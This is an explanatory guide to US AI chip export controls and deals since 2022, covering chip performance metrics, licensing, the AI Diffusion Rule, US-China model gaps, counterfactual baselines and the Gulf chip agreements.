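# How to judge AI chip export deals and controls against the alternatives

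## AI chips, export licences and the main decisions since 2022

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI system. The US company Nvidia designs the chips that AI developers use most, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres. The resulting processing power is called compute.

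Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to restrict who may have the most powerful AI chips. These legal rules forbid sending listed goods abroad, or giving access to them, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. According to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), BIS's main concern is China, which it thinks could use the chips to modernise its armed forces, develop nuclear weapons and spy.

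Some argue that selling chips to China keeps Chinese firms reliant on US technology and that a ban pushes China to build its own chips sooner. Others answer that the Chinese government pursues self-reliance whatever the United States does, and that imported chips fill a gap in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) presents both arguments. Buyers outside China, above all the Gulf states, also want very large numbers of chips and have money to invest in return.

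### What the chips do

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good enough. Running the finished model is called inference. Both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Graphics processors (GPUs), originally built for games, suit this work because they process many numbers in parallel.

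How fast a chip does this work depends on its processing speed, the number of operations it performs per second, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travel between the calculating units and the memory beside them. Training is usually limited by processing speed. Inference has two stages. The model first processes the user's whole request at once, which is also limited by processing speed. It then writes the answer one fragment at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each fragment. Bandwidth limits this second stage, because the calculating units spend much of it waiting for data. This bottleneck has worsened over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the processing speed of Nvidia's chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.4 years since the mid-2000s, while their memory size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

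To decide which chips need a licence, BIS scores processing speed with a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers in those operations

If a chip can handle several number lengths, its highest score counts. Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, above the 4,800 at which the main control begins. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, performs 296 trillion and scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a further category of control begins.

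Four Nvidia chips come up repeatedly in the debate. The H20 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and the B30A and B300 belong to its successor, Blackwell. Nvidia is already bringing out the next generation, Rubin. The speeds below come from a compilation by the bank MUFG, *AI Chart Weekly* (2025).

| Chip | Position on sales to China | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Approximate price |
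|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Approved August 2025 | 2,400 | 4.0 | $11,500 to buy |
| H200 | Approved January 2026 | 15,800 | 4.8 | $2.80 an hour to rent |
| B30A | Refused | 30,000 | 4.0 | About half the B300's |
| B300 | Restricted | 60,000 | 8.0 | $5.20 an hour to rent |

The prices are rough. Those for the H20, H200 and B300 come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It gives the median rent of an eight-chip server as $22.58 for the H200 and $41.24 for the B300, and the table divides those rents by eight. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites reports that the B30A has half the B300's performance at half its price.

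The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP but five sixths of its bandwidth, which makes it poor for training but decent for inference. TPP also overstates the B300's advantage over Hopper chips such as the H200, because the B300's score of 60,000 is based on 4-bit calculations, which Hopper chips cannot do. With 8-bit numbers, an H200 is about 44% as fast as a B300, compared with 26% by TPP. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no leading developer that used the extra 4-bit speed to train large models, though it expected some to try.

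### Why clusters matter more than single chips

Developers train leading models on clusters, which are groups of networked chips that work on one task. A buyer with weaker chips can reach the same total computing power by using more of them, but this costs more, and IFP's figures show roughly how much.

Matching one B300 server on 8-bit work takes 2.25 H200 servers. Together they cost about 23% more than the B300 server, need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and draw about 52% more power. In IFP's reference cluster, servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. The H200 cluster therefore costs about

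0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

times as much as the B300 cluster. IFP rounds this to a premium of 50%, which a government that wanted the compute badly enough could subsidise.

That estimate is for training with 8-bit numbers, and the H200 does worse in other conditions. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, an H200 cluster delivers about a fifth of the performance per dollar of a B300 cluster. The H200 can also do worse at inference on very large models, because Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in tightly linked groups of 72 and H200s in groups of eight. Industry experts told IFP that this typically cuts the H200's performance per dollar on such models by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Even so, the number of chips a country can buy matters at least as much as which model they are.

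### How the US government decides on a licence

The exporter, normally the company that sells the chips, applies for the licence. BIS reviews the application together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. If they disagree, the case can go to an interagency Operating Committee, then to the chair of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. As GAO notes, an executive order gives BIS 90 days from registering an application to decide it or refer it to the President.

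BIS chairs the Operating Committee, and the other departments have little time to escalate a disagreement. In the Congressional Research Service's view, this lets BIS influence and even determine outcomes. A bill in the previous Congress would have made the committee decide by majority vote.

Whether a licence is granted depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", reviewers start from refusal, and the applicant has to supply enough justification and evidence to change their minds. BIS confirmed in 2023 that approvals are still possible under this policy. Under "case-by-case review", reviewers start with no presumption either way.

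Decisions do not always follow the formal process. In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20 and refused to grant Nvidia one. President Trump later reversed that refusal, reportedly after negotiating some of the terms directly with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Other departments can still slow a decision, as the State Department did in early 2026 when it asked, during the review of H200 sales, for confirmation that the Chinese military would not use the chips.

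A licence permits an export but doesn't guarantee it, because the seller may decide not to ship or the buyer's government may block the import. Both possibilities have mattered for the H200.

### Counterfactuals and baselines

The effect of licensing a sale is the difference between what happens and what would have happened under a different decision, which is called the counterfactual. Suppose a foreign company buys 100 chips, but without the sale would have made or bought 40 equivalent chips elsewhere. The sale adds 60 chips, so crediting it with all 100 overstates its effect by two thirds.

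Comparing how many chips a buyer owned before and after a sale can overstate the sale's effect. If a company owned none in January and 100 in December, but would have owned 40 by December without the sale, the sale added only 60.

Governments usually have more than two options, so most decisions have several counterfactuals. Suppose officials could have licensed 50 chips instead of 100, and the company would then have found 20 more on its own, for a total of 70. The full sale adds 30 chips compared with the smaller sale and 60 compared with no sale. The baseline is the counterfactual an assessor chooses to measure from. Two careful people can disagree about the same deal because they chose different baselines, and often neither says which one they used.

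### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to settle in advance who could buy what was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which most people call the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it in its last days in office, in January 2025. Its main purpose was to stop China from getting compute through third countries, and it sorted the world into three tiers:

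- Tier I, the United States and 18 close partners, needed no licences.
- Tier II, most other countries, could import chips under licence. Data centres that passed a vetting programme would enjoy a presumption of approval, but the rule capped the total computing power that each company could build up in each country.
- Tier III, which included China, Russia and North Korea, faced a presumption of denial.

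The rule also required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed AI models to certain destinations, and exempted models whose weights anyone can download.

Governments in Tier II objected to their place in it, and some US companies thought the whole scheme too restrictive. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, but it did not formally do so for another eighteen months. During that time BIS declined to apply the rule. It enforced its worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips only for certain groups of countries (the United Arab Emirates was in one of them) and for companies with headquarters or parents in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Any comparison of a deal from that period with "existing policy" therefore depends on whether the phrase means the caps in the published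 rule or the looser practice that BIS followed.

### Chronology, October 2022 to December 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of chips that combined a TPP of at least 4,800 with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and were otherwise nearly the same as its restricted chips.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightened the limits so that they also covered the A800 and H800, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then designed the H20.
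- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule.
- May 2025: BIS announced the rule's withdrawal. In the same month the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed a framework for cooperation on AI, the first of the large Gulf arrangements.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales to China of the H20 and of the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
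- November 2025: BIS approved exports of advanced chips to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the UAE, both government-backed AI companies, reportedly in return for investment and security commitments.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. By the measure of Del Sozzo and colleagues, this cut the gap in TPP between Nvidia's best chip and the best one it could export from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.
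- 15 January 2026: BIS moved chips of the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions that include independent testing in the United States, as the law firm's summary in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what US customers receive of the same product. (The Congressional Research Service puts the cap at half of all production, but the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) ties it to US shipments.)
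- 26 February 2026: BIS sent the White House a draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, which reportedly would have tied the largest exports to foreign investment in US data centres or to security guarantees. It withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).
- 31 May 2026: Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reaffirmed that Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips even when they operate outside China.
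- 10 July 2026: BIS gave the UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight US technology companies licence-free access to advanced chips in the UAE, under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports, but the Chinese government had by then restricted H200 imports.
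- 19 November 2026: A rule on overseas data centres that rent substantial compute to Chinese companies took effect. It also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- 23 November 2026: BIS added seven entities to its list of restricted foreign companies. Several had ties to the Chinese company Alibaba or to Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre firm that reportedly supplied Chinese companies with access to Blackwell chips.

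Several of these decisions are provisional. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. BIS expects the firms either to have become US companies by then or to apply again. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has asked Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify in December 2026.

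## Choosing the outcomes to measure

A sale of H200s to China earns Nvidia money, gives Chinese developers more compute and may help the Chinese armed forces get better chips. An official who cares most about exports will call the sale a success, while one who cares most about keeping better chips from the Chinese armed forces will call it a mistake, even if they agree on every fact. So assessors have to state which outcomes they will measure before comparing the options.

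### Rival objectives

The United States long used export controls to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, announced the more ambitious aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. BIS told GAO that the speech previewed the rule BIS issued the following month.

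The two aims lead to different verdicts on the H200. The chip is about two generations behind Nvidia's newest, so selling it is compatible with staying a couple of generations ahead. But the sale is hard to reconcile with keeping the largest possible lead, because Chinese developers can do more with H200s than without them. Chris McGuire, one of three Council on Foreign Relations experts who give their views in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, concludes that the sale effectively ends the 2022 policy.

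David Sacks, who helped lead the Gulf negotiations for the White House, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang judge the contest by market share. They think the United States wins if the rest of the world runs its AI on American chips. Developers write programs for the chips they have and must rewrite and retest them to switch suppliers, so today's customers will probably keep buying from the same supplier. On this view, the United States gains when a Gulf company uses Nvidia chips, and the danger is that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, wins that customer first.

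Many China hawks reply that a chip works the same whoever sold it, so what matters is who gets to use it. The main question is whether a supplier keeps any influence after the sale, for instance because the buyer will want the next generation too. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another of the CFR experts, doubts that suppliers can keep such influence over China because, in Liu's view, Beijing buys chips now to learn from them and replace them later.

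Keeping chips from the Chinese military was an official reason for the 2022 rule. In principle, this aim allows sales to civilian companies, but according to GAO, BIS argued that Chinese policy promotes partnerships between private companies and the military, which makes it hard to tell what a buyer will use the goods for. Timing matters more for this aim than for the others. Michael Horowitz, the third CFR expert, expects the commercial competition to last many years but thinks military competition could peak sooner. Many US military leaders believe that Xi Jinping wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. If they are right, even a temporary boost to Chinese compute could matter.

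Some officials value a deal for its effect on a partner's loyalties. The US government backed Microsoft's expansion into the UAE partly to stop Chinese companies from entrenching themselves there. Controls also work better if allies adopt similar ones. *Balancing the Ledger*, an early review of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the allied response as piecemeal, noting that Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment but neither named China as a country of concern.

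Another outcome to measure is money. The US government takes a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales, and Gulf buyers have promised to invest in the United States. CSIS argues that losing the Chinese market could eventually weaken the technological lead that the controls are meant to protect, because US chip companies pay for research out of their revenue.

Finally, some people worry less about which country leads than about AI that helps to kill large numbers of people or escapes human control. They want dangerous systems to arrive later, or with better safeguards. Chip sales could help or hurt this aim. If Nvidia can't make more chips, those refused to a Chinese buyer go to someone else, which changes who uses the world's compute and how careful they are, but not the total amount. A large US lead might give American developers time to be cautious, but they might use it to move faster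 instead.

### What each measure captures

A sale affects these aims in several steps. It changes how many chips a country has, and therefore how much compute. More compute may lead to better AI models or let the country run its existing models for more users. These changes can then affect military power, prosperity and the risk of disaster, which are the outcomes governments ultimately care about. Chip counts and compute ratios are therefore intermediate measures. Model capability is closer to the final outcomes, but it is also an intermediate measure, since an army can have an excellent model and use it badly.

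Intermediate measures dominate the debate because they are quicker and easier to obtain. President Trump's H200 announcement sharply narrowed the gap in total processing performance (TPP) between Nvidia's best chip and its best exportable one, but it did not immediately improve any AI model. Measures closer to the final outcomes take longer to obtain, and more factors other than the policy affect them.

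| Outcome | Unit | Data source | Typical time lag | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered | Number or dollar value | Licences, company accounts | Weeks to months | Smuggled chips, rented compute |
| Compute advantage | Ratio of two countries' compute | Estimates from chip sales and speeds | Months | How well developers use the chips |
| Model capability | Test score, or months behind | Government and independent tests | Months to years | Unreleased models, number of users served |
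| Market share | US share of foreign spending on AI chips | Company accounts, industry estimates | Quarters | Whether sales bring any influence |
| Military use | Systems in service that depend on the chips | Procurement records, intelligence | Years | Secret programmes, civilian research the army later adopts |
| Partners' alignment | Controls adopted, Chinese equipment removed | Laws, agreements, inspections | One to several years | Promises that partners don't keep |
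| Revenue and investment | Dollars | Company accounts, government receipts | A quarter for sales, years for investment | What the same money would have done otherwise |
| Risk from AI | Dangerous abilities, strength of safeguards, incidents | Safety tests, incident reports | Months for tests, unknown for disasters | Rare catastrophes, untested models |

The lags are rough and depend on the control. A ban on new chips works slowly, because developers keep the chips they already own. A ban on renting compute can work faster, because the customer may lose access as soon as the contract ends.

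The last row needs its own unit because the gap in capability doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards prevent misuse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and that it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did. Z.ai also publishes the model's weights, so anyone who runs it on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

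### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually judge whether controls protect a US lead by the gap between the best US and Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The estimate covers models up to December 2025.

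The most careful measurements from 2026 are CAISI's. CAISI (2026) treats models like students sitting an exam with easy and hard questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI tested 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or sets of tasks, and estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. It put ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A Chinese model's lag is the time since US models reached the same level.

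DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 when CAISI tested it in April 2026, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. Eight months is the better of the two estimates, because CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and some are not public, so developers could not have trained for those. In its technical paper, DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of about three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

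GLM-5.2 followed in June 2026. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and estimates of the gap diverged. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests that the model cut the lag from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports an argument by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute that China had caught up, and its headline puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

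Tests of hacking ability gave very different results. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and US testing bodies asked models to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The most capable models gained complete control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

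Distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers, may be one reason for the mixed results. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so answers collected from its Claude models would contain little of that skill. If Kimi K3 was trained on such answers, it could match Western models on standard tests and still do much worse at hacking. In that case, the gap on standard tests is narrow partly because of access to American models, which has little to do with chips.

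Headlines often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

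These percentages are hard to interpret because the same difference in ability can produce a large gap on one test and a small gap on another. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99% of the time, DeepSeek's model should solve it 88% of the time, a gap of 11 percentage points. If GPT-5.5 solves a harder task 90% of the time, DeepSeek's model should solve it 39% of the time, a gap of 51 points. CAISI's actual results vary in the same way. The two models scored 99% and 96% on a set of school mathematics problems, but 78% and 44% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language.

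A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it can also mislead. If US models have just made a big jump, a Chinese model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber tasks by CAISI's measure, but it scored 21% on the exploit benchmark, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### Does more compute produce better models?

Judging a chip sale by its effect on models makes sense only if chips affect models. There is good evidence that they do, but the relationship is loose.

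Epoch AI estimates how many calculations developers used to train each model. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and scores 139 on Epoch's index. Grok 3, which the American company xAI announced a month later, has the same score but took about 3.5 × 10²⁶, almost 90 times as many. Better methods also have a large effect over longer periods. OpenAI trained the original GPT-4 with about six times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, but a version of DeepSeek-V3 released two years after GPT-4 scores 11 points higher. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart on the index.

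Even so, there are good reasons to think compute matters. DeepSeek was unusually quick to train a model to reason step by step, so Interconnects treats that model, R1, as a special case. Other companies soon had the same technique. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 to DeepSeek-V3.1's 139, using roughly 18 times as much compute, though the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Training figures also leave out the experiments before the final run and the compute used to produce any answers a developer copied from a rival's model.

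Measures of the model gap also leave out how widely models are used. A company with few chips can train an excellent model but be unable to serve many customers with it. McGuire points out that China has not so far built data centres around the world to compete with American ones, and Horowitz expects H200s to help it do so.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, and Premier Li Qiang have publicly cited the lack of Nvidia chips as a constraint on Chinese AI. These statements may be self-serving, since complaining about a shortage is a natural way to argue for lifting the controls. But they also reveal a weakness to customers and investors, which a company would rather avoid.

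More specific evidence came in November 2026, just after the United States restricted the overseas data centres from which Chinese companies rent compute. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the gap grew to a year and each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance at half its former speed. If it started six months behind the US frontier and the frontier kept its pace, it would be a year behind after twelve months.

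That is a forecast from anonymous sources about a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Z.ai's troubles are more concrete. The company missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). One of the sources blamed this partly on US companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new limits on compute could push the launch into 2027. Because the better defences and the chip rule came at about the same time, nobody will be able to attribute a slowdown in 2027 to the rule alone.

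McGuire argues that chips matter so much because China matches or surpasses the United States in everything else: data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If that is right, extra chips should help Chinese developers a great deal, because nothing else holds them back. Extra chips will help them less if they also lack good data, for example, and depend on American models for it.

### Did the 2022 controls work?

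*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that hardware controls are futile. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20 chips, which it could legally buy at the time, and the model matched or beat other leading open models on several tests.

Tencent used known techniques to get more out of the chips. It built the model from many smaller networks, called experts, and only some of them run on each fragment of text. It stored many numbers in 16 bits rather than 32, which can speed up training by up to 2.5 times on some chips. It also split the model across many chips so no single chip had to hold all of it. The H20 suited this approach because it has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the usual 80 on the restricted H100. Gupta and colleagues also found Tencent papers that mention H100s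 and A100s, both restricted, and describe how companies stockpile, smuggle and rent them.

These are two separate arguments. One is that chips get past the controls, which calls for either better enforcement or admitting that enforcement can't work. The other, more radical argument is that better software makes the limits on hardware pointless.

The Tencent case supports the radical claim less well than it seems to. The paper compares Tencent's model only with models whose weights were public, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2, so it does not show that Tencent matched the best closed American models. The H20 was also legal at the time, so Tencent's training a good model on it may just mean that BIS set the limit too high. BIS did start to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

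Efficiency gains also help both sides. Suppose US developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and a new technique makes every chip three times as useful. If everyone adopts it, the ratio is still ten to one. A discovery narrows the gap only while Chinese companies keep it to themselves, and they publish many of their discoveries.

Still, the software argument is strong when a government wants to keep a rival from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to simulate a particular weapon. The ratio is then irrelevant, because a threefold gain in efficiency lets the rival reach that level with a third of the chips, whatever the Americans do. Such gains appear to be continuing. Z.ai says that its latest release, GLM-5.4, performs as well with 750 billion parameters as models with two to three trillion. So *Whack-a-Chip* is a better argument against controls that aim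 to deny an ability permanently than against controls that aim to preserve a lead.

Nobody has observed what the gap between US and Chinese models would be without the controls. That weakens the other common argument that the controls failed, which is that the gap is narrow. Epoch puts the average gap at seven months. If Chinese models would have been two months behind with free access to chips, the controls added five months. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, the controls made no difference. If they would have been nine months behind, the controls shortened the US lead by two months.

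There is some reason to take that last possibility seriously. The curbs led Chinese companies to focus on open models built with what DW calls "good enough" technology, and these models have won them users and attention. Liu thinks that imposing controls and then relaxing them was worse than either course alone, because it pushed China towards self-reliance and showed it that Washington backs down.

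A wide gap between US and Chinese AI would not prove that the controls worked either, because American companies have other advantages, above all money. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web, though this excludes Chinese state funding. With 23 times the private investment, US companies might well have led without any controls.

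Comparing the years before and after October 2022 doesn't show whether the controls slowed Chinese AI, because Chinese companies still had stockpiles and could buy the chips that Nvidia designed to comply with each rule. In late 2023, CSIS called the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow China's progress in chips "a hypothesis—nothing more". Three years later, there is better evidence that the shortage affects Chinese developers. Given what developers report about their own plans and how much they pay and risk to get restricted chips, the controls have probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat, but no one can say with confidence by how many months.

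### Scoring one H200 sale

Suppose Nvidia sells Chinese companies $2.4 billion of H200s, the value of its licensed Hopper sales to China in one quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips. The baseline is no sale.

| Outcome | Score against no sale | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| US lead in compute and models | Negative: up to 80,000 more H200s in China | Zero if the buyers would have got the same compute anyway |
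| Denial of military uses | Zero or negative | Negative if the armed forces gain compute they would otherwise lack |
| American market share | Positive: $2.4 billion more in sales to China | Negative if Chinese cloud companies use the chips to take more business than this from US rivals |
| Revenue | Positive: $2.4 billion, of which the US government gets $0.6 billion | Zero if other buyers would have paid the same for the chips |

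The loss in the first row may not matter to someone who only wants to stay a couple of generations ahead, if the remaining lead is big enough. The military row is uncertain because military projects differ in how many chips they need. According to CSIS, Chinese military institutions have already bought H100s in small batches inside China, so a small project may gain nothing from a legal sale, while one that needs thousands of chips may gain a lot.

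Even the revenue gain depends on the baseline. If Nvidia had no other customers for these chips, the sale to China brings it $1.8 billion, before manufacturing costs, and brings the government $0.6 billion. If American companies would have bought all the chips at the same price, Nvidia would have earned the full $2.4 billion without the sale to China. In that case, the sale moves $0.6 billion from Nvidia to the government and adds nothing to the total. An official who approves the sale for its revenue accepts a smaller lead, and perhaps a stronger Chinese military, in return for between zero and $2.4 billion.

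## Listing the alternatives, with the Gulf agreements as the example

The H200 example compared a sale with only one alternative, no sale. But an export agreement also sets how many chips to send, who buys them, who runs them, where they are and what the exporting country gets in return. A government can change each of these terms separately, so an assessor can find most of the alternatives by varying one term at a time.

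Listing the alternatives is worthwhile before judging a deal or control, because people tend to pick the comparison that suits them. Supporters of the Gulf agreements compared them with a Gulf that bought Chinese chips, while opponents compared them with building the same data centres in the United States.

### What the governments agreed

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a site of ten square miles with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 would build the campus, starting with 1 gigawatt, and American companies would run the data centres and rent out the compute. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador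 in Washington set a target of 200 megawatts for 2026.

The announcement did not give the number of chips. Press reports put the limit at 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites a Bloomberg report that a fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, estimated that 5 gigawatts could power up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, so the campus would take five years to fill at 500,000 chips a year.

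Saudi Arabia's plans centre on Humain, whose first order was for 18,000 GB300s, a Blackwell product built around the B300. Company announcements suggested that sales would reach hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, according to *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025).

The licences of November 2025 were much smaller. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that this limit applies to each company. Humain had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000.

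| Term | Detail | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UAE campus | 5 gigawatts, with 200 megawatts due in 2026 | Announced |
| Chips for the UAE | 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Reported |
| First Saudi order | 18,000 GB300s | Announced by the companies |
| Licences of November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain | Announced |
| Security conditions of those licences | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | Announced, but without the actual requirements |
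| UAE investment in US data centres | At least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | Announced |
| Total UAE investment in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Announced, with few details |

Even supporters of the deals wanted to see the security conditions. In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, asked the Commerce Department to publish them so that chipmakers and data centre operators could plan.

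The promise to match the UAE's data centres with American ones, made in a White House statement quoted by Economy Middle East, is specific enough to check. The larger pledges are much vaguer. The business publication MEED reports that the campus was part of more than $200 billion of deals announced during Trump's visit, but ChinaTalk notes that the total includes aluminium, petroleum and aircraft, and that nobody has said how much of it is new.

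The $1.4 trillion pledge is $140 billion a year. In May 2025, the UAE's stock of direct investment in the United States was $38 billion, and its wealth funds held about $1.9 trillion. Keeping the pledge would take almost three quarters of the funds' holdings. An assessor should credit a deal only with investment that would not have happened without it, which is probably a small part of the headline figure.

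### The case for the deals

David Sacks argued that the test of these deals was whether China wished it had made them. He thought China obviously did, and that Trump had made them first. But even if China would have liked a deal with the Gulf, that shows only that the Gulf's friendship is worth something, not that the United States got good terms.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, made a more detailed case, arguing that the Gulf offered money to build data centres, electricity, and a lasting attachment to American technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answered these arguments in the post that ChinaTalk published with comments by its editor, Jordan Schneider.

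Mowshowitz doubted that money was scarce. Large American technology companies were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could borrow cheaply. If they could afford every chip Nvidia made, Gulf money would mostly add another bidder for the same chips. Mowshowitz also doubted that the deals would tie the Gulf to American technology, because a customer can often switch to another AI model by changing a few lines of code. Switching to another make of chip is harder. The deals can also make the United States dependent on the UAE, which can cut off power to the chips once they are in Abu Dhabi.

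Mowshowitz conceded that electricity was clearly valuable. The economist Tyler Cowen put more weight on it, arguing that local opposition would stop Americans from building data centres fast enough. Cowen leaned towards making the deals but had "very little confidence in anyone's judgments here, my own included".

### Refusing, or approving fewer chips

The US government could have refused the sales immediately, because its rules already required a licence for every advanced chip sold to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. If Mowshowitz is right that American companies had enough money, and they also had enough electricity, they would have bought the chips. Otherwise some chips would have waited in storage or gone to buyers in other countries. The Gulf states would have used their electricity and capital for other things, and perhaps made fewer investments in the United States.

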